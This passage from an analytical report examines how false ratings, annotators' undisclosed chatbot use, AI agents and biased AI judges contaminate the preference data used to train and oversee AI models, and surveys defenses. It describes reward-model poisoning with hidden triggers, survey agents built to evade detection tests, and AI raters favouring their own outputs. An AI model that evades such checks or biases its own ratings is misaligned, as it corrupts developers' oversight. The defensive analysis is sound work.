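An attacker also has limited control over which ratings a developer uses. Suppose a chatbot collects 10 million hearts and the developer samples 100,000 of them. If an attacker added a thousand, only about ten would reach the training set. The effect depends on the attacker's share of the hearts on the targeted subject, which sampling leaves roughly the same, but a small campaign may leave too few examples for the model to learn from. Han and colleagues' sampling made a message with a heart about 110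 times as likely to be selected as one without, so a false heart was much more likely to enter the data than an honest user's decision not to react.

Control over the prompts matters most for triggers. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the developer would train the policy on the same prompts that annotators had written for the reward model. If the developer used fresh prompts, the trigger would never appear, and the policy could not learn the hidden behavior. Fresh prompts would not protect against a general preference for one brand, political position or style, because some fresh prompts would raise the same subject. A forum manipulator can write the question, write the favored answer and vote, but he can't know which threads a developer will collect or what prompts the policy will later receive.

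None of these papers documents false ratings changing a deployed model. Their evidence comes from stored datasets, simulated logs and models trained for the experiments. The lack of a known case is only weak reassurance, because developers rarely publish how they use feedback, and a user who noticed that a chatbot often recommended one brand could not trace this to false ratings.

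## What changes when AI systems do the rating for people

The attackers in those experiments wanted to change what a model learned. An annotator who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better may only want to finish sooner, but his label still contaminates the data.

### Paid annotators who use chatbots

Developers who distrust public votes can pay people to compare answers instead, but annotators often have a financial reason to work fast. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, used a language model when asked to summarize research abstracts. They based the estimate on keystroke records and a classifier for machine-written text. The figure is a poor guide to other tasks because chatbots are well suited to summarizing, and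 it is now three years old.

Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that multiple contractors who help improve OpenAI's models had been fired for using AI. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026), they had used it to complete evaluation tasks, although internal rules prohibit ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and even AI detectors. OpenAI has thousands of contractors, so these dismissals don't show how common the practice is.

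Better numbers come from online survey platforms, some of which also supply people for data labeling. Concern about these platforms grew after Westwood (2025) built an AI survey respondent, described in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. The program took on a persona with an age, income and education, remembered its earlier answers, and typed with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, it always typed 17. Its answers also varied with the persona's education. It named 95.5% of US state capitals as a postgraduate and 30% as someone who had not finished high school.

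Westwood's experiment showed what such a program can do but didn't measure how many people use one. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing a single survey is much easier than keeping an account active on a platform that tracks devices and behavior over time. One of the five authors works for Prolific, a survey platform, and another used to advise it.

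Prolific also funded a study that found little AI use. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 from MTurk. Westwood points out that outsiders can't check the result because Prolific hasn't given them access to the detector. The study also used participants with high approval ratings, who may be more careful than most.

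The newest evidence comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 tests on AI agents and on people they had met in person, then kept the five that best separated the two groups. Every commercial agent that worked without human help failed at least one of the five, compared with only 2.4% of the people. On seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on MTurk. If the tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of people, agents made up about 4% of respondents on Prolific and 40% on MTurk. The failure rate on Prolific was not statistically different from the in-person rate.

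An agent built with full knowledge of the tests evaded every one it faced. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a $1 payment. This kind of fraud loses money today, but cheaper models could make it profitable.

Respondents who failed the tests also rated the use of AI to complete surveys as more ethical, averaging 2.47 against 1.04 for the others. Grace Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that AI agents can distort results. But people who send an AI to fill in a survey presumably do find it more acceptable, so some of the AI's answers may have matched their views.

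All these figures come from surveys, and the problem could be better or worse in preference labeling. Developers can supervise their annotators more closely than a survey platform does, but choosing between two answers takes a single click and leaves no text to check. The tests also look mainly for agents that do the whole job, so they may miss a person who reads the task, asks a chatbot which answer is better and clicks on that one. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes partial help and full delegation as points on a continuum. Some agents can pass control back to their owner for a CAPTCHA and then continue.

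### Agents that like and rate for their owners

People are also beginning to let AI agents run their social media accounts, and some tools let an agent like posts. These likes come from real people's accounts with their permission, so checks for Sybil accounts won't find them. Whether they contaminate preference data depends on who made the judgment. If a customer tells her agent to give a kettle four stars, the rating is hers, but if she tells it to review everything she bought this month and it chooses four stars for the kettle, the rating is synthetic, even though she doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

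Other people can influence these judgments. In *The Like Trap*, Xing, He and Li (2026) ran a simulated social feed in which agents based on six language models acted for 50 users. The feed contained 2,000 ordinary posts and 200 that the researchers had written to attract each agent's likes. Four of the six models liked every type of crafted post more often than ordinary ones. GPT-5.4, for example, liked 6% of the ordinary posts it saw and between 7% and 11% of the crafted ones, depending on the type. The other two models liked both about equally.

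The feed then recommended more posts like those the agent had already liked. After an average of 179 to 247 rounds, depending on the model, at least half of the displayed posts came from the group least related to the user's profile. Many crafted posts would not have qualified for the feed without the agent's earlier likes.

The simulation made the manipulator's work easier than a real platform would. It had one user at a time, ignored the popularity and age of posts, and assumed that the manipulator knew the user's biography. A test with OpenClaw, a working AI assistant, gave similar results, but it used the same simulated feed. Xing and colleagues also didn't train a model on the likes. A developer who did would be using likes that partly reflect what appeals to the agents and partly what manipulators wrote for them, all recorded under the names of real users.

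### What a reward model learns from AI raters

AI raters can be biased even when no one is manipulating them. Several studies have found that language models favor their own answers, a bias known as self-preference. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that AI raters also favor answers from other models trained on text the rater wrote.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the copies, or "students", against each other. For each student, the researchers compared the win rate from its own teacher with the win rate from the other student's teacher:

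leakage = (own teacher's win rate − average of the two) / average of the two

If a student wins 60% of comparisons when its teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, the leakage is 20%. The published score averages this over both students.

The score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with Mistral 7B as the student. The table shows how the score varied with the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers.

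| Relationship | Leakage |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Student of the judge wrote the answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, different version | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

In a test more relevant to preference data, Dawei Li and colleagues had the large models label preference pairs, as in ordinary AI feedback, and trained the students on those labels with DPO. The leakage was only 5.2%. A label conveys much less of the rater's style than a full answer does, so training only on an AI model's labels transfers less of its preferences to the student.

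The bias seems to depend largely on surface features. Having another model rewrite the answers to remove their style reduced the leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting reduced it to 9.8%. The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers, so asking an AI rater whether it is biased would be of little use. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and higher on writing and programming.

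Preferences for length and formatting can pass into the reward model in the same way, although Lambert considers these easier to detect and reduce than a tendency to flatter. Human readers also mark down reviews they suspect a chatbot wrote, while an AI rater may favor them because they resemble its own writing. In a dataset that mixes human and AI ratings without labels, this disagreement would look like an ordinary difference of opinion.

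### Why more raters don't cancel the errors

Developers often ask several people to judge the same pair, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. Mistakes that raters share do not. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, then n raters are worth only this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between raters' errors (ρ) is 0.2, a hundred raters provide only as much information as 4.8 independent ones, and adding more raters can never raise that number above five. If everyone copies the same verdict from the same chatbot, ρ is 1 and a hundred raters provide only as much information as one, just as a hundred Sybil accounts would. A fixed bias is worse still. If every rater favors bulleted lists, the average of a million ratings is as biased toward them as a single rating.

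Annotators who make the same errors can also look reliable. One way to judge annotators without knowing the right answers is to check whether they agree with their peers. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) explains that this method fails when workers can all consult the same source, such as a language model, because their copied answers agree. Careful annotators who differ over a matter of taste would score worse. The researchers consider preference labeling particularly at risk because human judgment is the standard there.

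Using several AI models as raters helps only if their biases differ. In the preference leakage experiments, the score for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero. That could mean either that neither judge favored its own student or that both judges had the same preferences. The score compares one judge with the other, so it can't detect a bias they share.

### Recommenders trained on AI-written reviews

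AI-written text can also carry less information about people's preferences, even when the star ratings are honest. In *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems*, Ziv, Unger and Geva (2026) tested this with TripAdvisor hotel reviews, keeping the real ratings and changing only the text. For one set, AI rewrote the guests' reviews. For a second set, a language model wrote new reviews from the ratings and facts about the hotel, without seeing what the guests had written.

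The AI reviews were more alike. In samples of 1,000, the human reviews covered 22 of 28 emotions, the rewritten ones 14 and the fully generated ones nine. The researchers then trained a recommender on the text of past reviews to predict how many stars a user would give a hotel. The table shows its typical error in stars (root mean square error), so lower is better.

| Text used in training | Text used in testing | Error |
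|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.154 |
| Human | Human | 1.014 |
| AI-rewritten | AI-rewritten | 1.029 |
| AI-generated | AI-generated | 1.052 |
| Human | AI-generated | 1.011 |
| AI-generated | Human | 1.041 |

The rewritten reviews kept about 89% of the improvement that human text gave over no text, and the generated ones kept about 73%. A guest who has a chatbot tidy up her review therefore does little damage. A platform that generates the text loses more of the improvement but still does better than with ratings alone, so generated reviews could be useful for new hotels with few reviews.

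A recommender trained on human reviews did better than one trained on AI reviews, even when both were tested on AI text. Ziv and colleagues conclude that platforms should base training on human reviews even if most of the reviews they later process come from AI.

These results probably understate the harm from fake reviews, because every AI review in the study matched a real guest's rating. They also come from one recommender and one type of business, and the loss of variety might affect a reward model differently.

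### When a model's ratings train its successor

AI raters create a feedback loop when they rate a similar model's answers and the ratings train that model's next version. The next version may then supply both the answers and the ratings for its successor. The preference leakage experiments include one step of this process. When a student model wrote the training answers for a second student, the original teacher still favored the second student almost as much as before, with a leakage of 19% to 22%. A bias passed on through a model's text can thus survive another generation. The experiment went no further and did not use the judges' verdicts to choose the training data.

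A simple model shows what could happen over more rounds. Suppose a share p of a model's answers contain some feature, such as a bulleted list. For every prompt, the model writes two answers, a rater picks one, and the next model learns to imitate the winners exactly. If only one answer has the feature, it wins with probability s. Both answers have the feature with probability p², and exactly one has it with probability 2p(1 − p), so the next model's share is:

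p² + 2p(1 − p)s = p + (2s − 1)p(1 − p)

The share grows whenever s is even slightly above one half, and in the long run it approaches 100%. If s is 55% and half of the answers have lists at first, the share is 52.5% after one round, 73% after ten and about 96% after thirty. If the raters' taste reflects what people really want, the model gets steadily better at pleasing them. But its answers also become less varied, and the minority who dislike lists eventually stop getting answers without them.

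Dishonest raters can change whether the share of answers recommending a brand rises or falls over repeated rounds. In the earlier kettle example, honest raters chose the answer with the brand 45% of the time, and a hired group with a tenth of the votes raised this to 50.5%. Suppose half of the first model's answers recommend the brand. After ten rounds, that share would fall to 27% with honest raters only, but rise to 52.5% with the hired group. The gap between the two cases widens from less than 3 points after the first round to about 26 after the tenth, even though the group's share of the votes never grows.

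Fresh human data limits the drift. In the example with lists, suppose a tenth of each round's training answers come from people, who use lists half of the time. The share of answers with lists then settles at about 69% instead of approaching 100%. Annotators who secretly use chatbots weaken this protection by passing off AI output as human data.

The calculation assumes that the raters' preferences stay fixed, that nothing else about an answer affects the choice, and that each model copies its training data perfectly. In practice, developers change their data, raters and methods between versions, and they can correct a feature that becomes too common. The results therefore show a tendency that developers can interrupt and are not a forecast. If each new model also became a rater and favored its own style more strongly, s would rise and the drift would speed up.

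### The case for AI feedback

Many developers use AI raters because they work. Lambert writes that human preference data can cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, and that teams often discard more of the early batches because of poor quality. Many teams new to this kind of training therefore use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead. Tan and colleagues' gains from user-written text also came from preference pairs labeled by a reward model. In research that Yichi Zhang and colleagues review, GPT models labeled emotions in text more consistently and reliably than human annotators did.

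Human labels are also a weaker standard than they may seem. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's recorded preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often answer without holding a real opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. Neither a careless answer nor one copied from a chatbot records a real preference, and the chatbot's answer may be the better of the two.

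AI raters have this problem too. Wu tried similar swaps on fifteen AI judges and found that they noticed the swaps mainly by comparing the text with their earlier reasoning. When they couldn't see that reasoning, they missed more than half of the swaps. Under explicit social pressure, they almost always accepted the swapped preference.

Developers who use AI feedback openly can also correct its faults. In one test, Dawei Li and colleagues used a separate set of examples to correct GPT-4's bias towards its students, reducing their measure of it from 17.8 to 7.3. They could do this because they knew which model had given the verdicts and had human labels to compare them with.

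Undisclosed AI labels prevent developers from reliably checking an AI judge against human ratings. Suppose a judge agrees with real people 70% of the time, and a developer tests it against labels from paid annotators. If the annotators secretly used the same judge for 30% of those labels, the measured agreement would be 79% (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 100%), and the developer would trust the judge more than they should.

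## How training pipelines can be protected

Developers rarely know which labels in a dataset are false, so most defenses limit the damage from false labels without identifying them. Developers can use some of these defenses when choosing what data to collect and whose ratings to count, and others during training or on the finished reward model.

### Choosing what to collect

The simplest precaution is to use only ratings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when people still wrote nearly all posts. This cutoff doesn't exclude rigged votes, since Glenski and Weninger's software voted on Reddit years earlier.

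Old posts can also have new votes. Anyone can upvote a 2019 answer today, so a developer who downloads old posts now gets a mixture of old and new votes. To exclude the new ones, the developer needs a copy made before the cutoff or a date for every vote. But the platform had less time to remove fakes before an early copy was made. Amazon took more than 100 days on average to delete the bought reviews that Sherry He and colleagues tracked. A developer could take the vote totals from an early copy and drop any post that the platform has since removed. For newer data, waiting several months before copying it would also give the platform time to remove fakes.

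Frozen preference data becomes less useful as chatbots change. At Meta, Nie and colleagues trained a series of reward models on their annotators' comparisons, adding newer data each time. The September 2024 model picked the preferred reply in 72.5% of comparisons from its own period, but in only 57.5% of those from late December. A model retrained with the December data scored 74.2% on the late December comparisons. The annotation guidelines had barely changed, so the drop most likely came from changes in the conversations and replies. Votes on algebra answers probably stay useful for longer than preferences about chatbot characters.

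The retrained model also did as well as the September model on the September comparisons, so training on new data did not undo what it had learned from the old data. A developer could therefore train on a large frozen set first, then add a smaller, better-supervised set of recent comparisons.

AI developers may have little new forum data to add. Programmers now take many of their questions to chatbots, and the number of new questions on Stack Overflow has fallen steeply since ChatGPT's release. Older votes make up a growing share of the total, and some of them went to answers about software that has since changed. A less active forum is also easier to manipulate, because two false votes are enough to win when only one honest reader votes.

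### Checking who rated

A developer can record the provenance of each rating, meaning where it came from and when, to keep some evidence about the rater. A company that collects feedback in its own product could add a few broad facts to each preference pair, such as whether the account is over a year old and has a confirmed phone number. If it later discovers a campaign of fake ratings, it can find the affected ratings, remove them and retrain. A developer who downloads vote totals from a forum usually can't do this.

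Filtering by account age or proof of purchase can miss manipulated reviews, because manipulators can let new accounts age or buy old ones, and reviewers in refund schemes do buy the product.

Proof of personhood, a stricter test, is a credential showing that its holder is a real person who has not already received one, ideally without revealing who the person is. The issuer has to check for duplicates, using government documents or biometrics. World, a project that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, scans irises. Cryptography can then give holders a different pseudonym on each site, so sites can't link their accounts. Such a credential resembles the certificate that Friedman and Resnick discussed in 1999.

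If 900 honest people vote on whether an answer should recommend a brand of kettle, and 45% favor the brand, a man with 100 accounts can reverse the result. If voting requires a credential and each person can have only one, he has one vote in 901 and would need 90 accomplices to win. The Singapore review seller, who paid people on Telegram to post his reviews, could still have recruited that many. The credential also doesn't prove that its holder made the judgment, since a customer could let an AI agent vote for her using a valid credential.

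The privacy risk is considerable. Nobody can replace an iris after a data leak, and regulators in several countries have restricted World's scanning. Even under a pseudonym, a person's votes can expose her if someone collects them all, because they may suggest her health, politics or employer. Kim and colleagues trained their writing assistant on votes from r/SuicideWatch, and people in crisis may well avoid a forum that asks for identification. A developer would then have fewer false votes, but would have votes only from people willing to identify themselves.

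### Limiting how much one rater counts

Developers can also cap the influence of each account. Nie and colleagues capped each character at 3% of the conversations in their training data so that a few popular characters wouldn't dominate. The same rule could apply to raters. In Lam and Riedl's film experiment, 100 invented users supplied about a quarter of all ratings because each rated every film. The honest users averaged 134 ratings. Capping each user at that number would have cut the invented users' share to a few percent, but it would also have discarded many ratings from the most active honest users.

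If developers cap only the total number of votes per account, an account can still use all of its votes on one subject, so they would also need a cap per subject. Neither cap stops someone who controls thousands of accounts.

Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe a limit that rises as a rater proves useful. They first published the algorithm, called the influence limiter, in 2007. It works as follows:

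1. The recommender predicts how a particular person, the target, will rate an item.
2. Another user rates the item, which changes the prediction.
3. When the target eventually rates the item, the system checks whether the change made the prediction more or less accurate, and adds to or subtracts from the other user's credit.
4. The system limits that user's influence on the next item, so that the worst possible error would cost no more than the credit earned so far plus a small starting allowance.

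Each account starts with an allowance of c/n, where c is the total damage the operator will accept and n is the number of fake accounts the operator wants to withstand. Resnick and Sami proved that, under mild technical assumptions, an attacker with n accounts can't do more than c damage. An account that first rates honestly can later do more harm, but no more than the good it has already done plus its starting allowance.

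Suppose one completely wrong prediction counts as 1 unit of damage, and the operator will accept a total of 1 unit from 1,000 fake accounts. Each new account then starts with an allowance of 0.001 and has almost no effect. If an honest rater's allowance grows by 10% with each rating, she reaches full influence after 73 ratings. Protecting against a million fake accounts, a thousand times as many, would require a starting allowance of 0.000001, only about doubling her wait to 145 ratings.

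The example follows the general result that the information lost from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to log(n/c). Resnick and Sami also proved that any other system with the same guarantee must have a loss of this order in the worst case, because an informed rater can't be distinguished from a lucky guesser until they have rated many items. If an attacker can create unlimited accounts, a safe system must ignore all raters. The limiter can therefore supplement identity checks, which keep accounts scarce, but can't replace them.

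Applying it to preference data raises further problems. A film fan eventually watches the film and rates it, but no later event reveals which forum answer was better. A developer could instead give credit to voters who agree with trusted annotators on some of the same pairs of answers, but honest people with unusual tastes would then earn little influence. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a protocol that protects every group of honest users at once, including groups with incompatible tastes, but it covers users deciding whether to interact with one another, not ratings of text.

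The guarantee also covers only net damage across all items. A hired group could earn credit by voting sensibly on cookery questions, then use it to cast false votes about one brand of kettle. The total damage would stay within the limit, but the answers about kettles would be wrong. Separate credit for each subject would prevent this, but honest raters would have to earn credit again in every subject. Finally, the limiter counts only a rating's immediate effect on the prediction, so it does not count the harm done when an early false vote influences later voters.

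### Training that tolerates random errors

Some false labels will get past all these checks. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, changed the training penalty to compensate for them. Write L(w,l) for the usual DPO penalty on a pair with recorded winner w and loser l, and L(l,w) for the penalty with the two swapped. If a share e of the labels has flipped at random, the corrected penalty is:

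[(1 − e) × L(w,l) − e × L(l,w)] / (1 − 2e)

To see why it works, suppose people really prefer A to B. The record shows A as the winner with probability 1 − e, and B with probability e. In the average over the two cases, the L(B,A) terms cancel, which leaves:

[(1 − e)² − e²] × L(A,B) / (1 − 2e) = L(A,B)

The last step holds because (1 − e)² − e² equals 1 − 2e. So, on average, training proceeds as if every label were correct. The same correction works for a separate reward model.

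The correction replaces an observed vote share q with (q − e)/(1 − 2e). In the earlier example, 80% of people preferred A, but 10% random flips reduced A's recorded share to 74%. The correction gives (0.74 − 0.10)/0.80, which is the original 80%.

The correction fails against the hired group that cast a tenth of the votes and raised one kettle brand's share from 45% to 50.5%. It assumes that random flips have pulled the result towards 50%, so it moves the result away from 50%, to 50.6%, which is slightly further from the truth. Using the actual share of wrong labels, 5.5%, also gives about 50.6%. The right formula here would be (q − e)/(1 − e), where e is the group's share of the votes, which gives 45%. To use it, a developer would have to know which answer the group favored and how many votes it cast, and could then simply delete those votes.

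Even for random errors, the correction requires more data. Chowdhury and colleagues show that matching the performance of clean labels takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs, where e is the flip rate. That is about 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, and 25 times as many at 40%. At 50%, the labels contain no information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the flip rate for most real annotation between 5% and 20%.

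In one test, Chowdhury and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 preference pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences and scored the results from 0 to 1. Plain DPO averaged 0.88, and the version corrected for flipped labels averaged 0.99, the same as training on clean labels. The task was easy because the researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment.

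The correction did less well on ordinary preference data. In tests by Jiazheng Zhang and colleagues on three public datasets, it raised the average accuracy of reward models from 67.8% to 70.0% at a 20% flip rate, but lowered it from 63.4% to 62.3% at 40%. The need for 25 times as much data may explain the drop.

Real error rates also vary from prompt to prompt. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that people disagree more about ambiguous prompts. A single value of e will be too low for some prompts and too high for others. If a developer assumes that 10% of labels are flipped on a question where every label is honest, the correction turns an 80–20 split into 87.5–12.5 and understates the minority's size.

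### Filtering and reweighting pairs

Jiazheng Zhang and colleagues' method, collaborative reward modeling, trains two reward models side by side and removes suspicious preference pairs during training. For each batch, each model ranks the pairs by how strongly its predictions agree with their labels, and the other model trains only on the top-ranked pairs. The models filter data for each other because a model that filters its own data tends to keep pairs that confirm its earlier mistakes. In the researchers' tests, self-filtering worked less well. Training also moves from easy pairs to harder ones, which keeps the two models at a similar level.

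With 40% of the labels flipped, the method raised accuracy from 63.4% to 68.2% on average. The largest gain, 9.94 points on RewardBench, came from models trained on Anthropic's data. With no added flips, the average gain was still 4.4 points, which suggests that the original datasets already contained many errors or pairs too ambiguous to help. All these tests used 3-billion-parameter models, and the added flips were random.

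Random flips are hard for a model to learn because they contradict the rest of the data, but votes from a hired group are consistent with one another. Both models could learn to prefer the group's brand of kettle and then accept each other's selections, much as annotators who copy the same chatbot appear to confirm one another. The filter may also discard honest minority opinions, because those labels also conflict with a model's predictions.

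In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compared random errors with patterned ones. To create the patterned errors, they flipped labels to favor shorter answers, then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Once the flips reached 20%, Dr. DPO, an earlier method for noisy labels, did worse than plain DPO. A developer who guards against the wrong kind of error can therefore get a worse model than one who uses no protection.

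Cho and colleagues' alternative, GAPO, reweights pairs without estimating a flip rate. For each batch, it changes the model slightly in the direction that most weakens the batch's preferences and measures how much each pair's margin shrinks. Pairs whose margins shrink most get less weight. GAPO was the most accurate method at every flip rate they tested, for both random and length-based flips. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter model and 20% random flips, it only narrowly beat Dr. DPO, with an adjusted win rate of 27.8% against 27.4%. In the length experiment, many honest labels still favored longer answers, but on an obscure subject there may be no honest labels to make the false ones look unstable.

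A deliberate attacker can do damage with far fewer flips. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which reversing 0.3% of labels got past conventional defenses. Yang, Xu and Lai plan for the worst case in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They score each pair by how much its two answers differ in the features the model uses. This difference determines how much a flip can change training, and it stays the same whichever answer the label favors, so an attacker can't disguise an influential pair by reversing its label. The developer chooses K, the largest number of flips that seems possible, and removes the K highest-scoring pairs. Another version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

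The method limits the damage from any K flipped labels without finding them, but the proof covers only a simplified form of DPO, and the experiments beyond that form used small models. The method discards honest pairs even if nobody has attacked the data. It also assumes that the attacker reverses labels in an existing dataset, whereas members of the public mostly add new labels.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, instead recommend training a first reward model on all the data and keeping only the pairs whose two answers receive very different scores. When they asked GPT-4 to judge 512 pairs twelve times each, it agreed with the original labels on 83% of the fifth with the widest score gaps, but on fewer than half of the fifth with the narrowest. Answers with very different scores must also have different features,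 so Yang and colleagues' method would remove some of the pairs that Lin and colleagues value most.

Dropping pairs to which a first reward model gives similar scores makes sense when annotators are careless or the questions are ambiguous, and it also removes many forum pairs that a vote or two could decide. But that model is trained on the contaminated data. If a campaign has already trained it to score a brand higher, the false pairs will have a wide gap between their scores, and the filter will keep them.

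A much simpler filter works against known surface biases. Nie and colleagues screened out pairs of replies that differed too much in length or number of emojis. If the two replies are about equally long, a reward model has less opportunity to learn that longer is better, whether that bias comes from attackers, AI raters or sincere readers.

### Auditing the reward model

A developer can check the result against a trusted set of pairs that people have judged under supervision and that the developer keeps out of training. Without supervision, people could secretly copy their labels from a chatbot, which would make the test unreliable.

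The size of the set depends on the shift the developer wants to detect. A standard approximation is:

number of pairs ≈ 7.85 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected share and d is the size of the shift. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Halving d quadruples the number of pairs needed. The table gives four examples.

| What the developer wants to detect | Trusted pairs needed |
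|---|---|
| Accuracy falls from a known 70% to 68% | About 4,100 |
| The same fall, if 10% of the trusted labels are wrong | About 6,900 |
| A 2-point difference between two reward models tested on the same pairs, if they disagree on 10% of them | About 2,000 |
| Preference for a kettle brand shifts from 45% to 50.5% | About 640 |

In the third row, the disagreement rate of 0.1 replaces p(1 − p). Comparing an old and a new reward model on the same pairs is efficient because only the pairs where they disagree can show a difference.

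An audit of overall accuracy is nearly useless against a narrow campaign. If kettles make up 1,000 of a million pairs and the reward model gets them all wrong, its overall accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. Detecting that drop would take more than 1.6 million trusted pairs. The developer would do better to choose subjects that someone has a reason to manipulate and test each one separately. Testing a hundred subjects with 640 pairs each would require 64,000 judgments.

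For some subjects, the developer can avoid most of that work. For example, it could take a few hundred answers that recommend a kettle, change only the brand name and compare the scores. Consistently higher scores for one brand would be suspicious. The test requires no human judgments, but it finds only the preferences that somebody thinks to look for.

A trusted set is more informative when it includes several judgments per pair. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair, and trained a reward model on the pairs where all three agreed. The model's accuracy on single judgments was 59.0% both before and after training, because noise in those judgments hid the improvement. On unanimous pairs, its accuracy rose from 66.8% to 70.9%.

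A set with only unanimous pairs has a different weakness, because it leaves out the closely divided questions that take the fewest false votes to reverse. Measuring opinion on those questions one pair at a time takes many judgments. Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating a single pair's true split to within 10 points, with 95% confidence, takes up to 97. It is usually better to collect a few judgments on each of many similar pairs.

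Measuring accuracy alone can also miss damage. Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's data with different shares of the labels swapped at random. The swaps reduced the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers more than they reduced accuracy. Halving this gap took 16% swapped labels in a small model and 33% in a larger one. The small model also came to rely more on length, with the correlation between answer length and score rising from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of the labels swapped. An audit should therefore track score gaps and surface features such as length, as well as accuracy. Shrinking gaps suggest random errors, while a coordinated campaign could widen the gaps on its chosen subject.

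A trusted set can also guide repairs to other data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used one to clean a collection of 40 million pairs. They tested a reward model on pairs that people had carefully verified, then searched the unverified data for pairs similar to those it got wrong. Language models relabeled these, guided by human-labeled examples. After eight rounds, the researchers used the resulting reward model, along with another trained only on human-verified labels, to process the remaining data automatically.

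Liu and colleagues kept 26 million preference pairs. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on them averaged 79.3 across seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. The result shows that a modest amount of human checking can improve a very large dataset. The main comparison included no planted votes, so it didn't test resistance to manipulation. The automatic stage also keeps pairs that match the reward model's high-confidence predictions, so a bias that the human checks missed could pass through it.

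### Giving public signals a minor role

Developers can also give public feedback a small weight beside other rewards, as Han and colleagues did at Meta. If false votes shift the public score by d, a developer who wants to keep the odds of the favored answer from rising by more than a factor f can set the weight w at:

w = τ × ln(f) / d

In the kettle example, the hired group shifted the score by about 0.22. With τ = 0.1, a weight of 0.04 would keep the odds within about 10% of what they would be without that shift.

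The developer won't know d in advance, so a fixed ceiling is safer. Han and colleagues' reward model for hearts outputs a probability, which is always between 0 and 1. If a developer added this probability to the total reward with a weight of 0.1, again with τ = 0.1, all the hearts together, honest and false, could multiply the odds of an answer by at most about 2.7. Ordinary Bradley–Terry scores have no such limit unless the developer imposes one.

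A low weight reduces the influence of honest feedback just as much. It also works only if the other rewards come from different evidence. A helpfulness model trained on the same forum votes would give the same brand higher scores and add to the shift.

### Matching defenses to threats

The table summarizes where each defense is most useful. The entries are judgments based on how the methods work and on the tests described above.

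| Defense | Most useful against | Little help against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived data from before ChatGPT | Machine-written posts and recent campaigns | Older vote-rigging | Outdated preferences |
| Waiting before copying new data | Fakes that the platform later removes | Fakes that the platform misses | Delay |
| Account age and verification | Throwaway accounts | Aged accounts and paid people | Lost votes from newcomers |
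| Proof of personhood | Sybil accounts | Paid people and AI agents acting for their owners | Privacy and fewer raters |
| Caps per account | A few very active accounts | Large numbers of accounts | Lost ratings from active honest users |
| Influence limiter | Random raters and a limited number of Sybil accounts | Unlimited accounts, or damage saved for one subject | Lost early ratings from honest users |
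| Noise-corrected loss | Random flips at a known rate | Coordinated votes and shared AI biases | More data |
| Collaborative reward modeling | Random flips | Coordinated votes and shared AI biases | Lost minority opinions |
| GAPO | Random flips and some patterned ones | False labels on obscure subjects | Less weight on some honest pairs |
| Removing high-impact pairs | Deliberate flips of influential labels | New false pairs | Lost informative pairs |
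| Matching answers on length and emojis | Biases towards those features | Biases about content | Fewer usable pairs |
| Trusted audit set | Broad shifts, and narrow ones on tested subjects | Campaigns on untested subjects | Thousands of supervised judgments |
| Low weight for public signals | Any false public rating, in proportion to the weight | Biases that the other rewards share | Smaller gains from honest feedback |

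## What contaminated feedback means for human oversight of AI

Preference data is a form of human oversight. Developers use people's judgments to decide which behavior training should encourage and to check the result, for example by testing whether users prefer a new model to the old one. False ratings can therefore both change what a model learns and hide the change from its developer.

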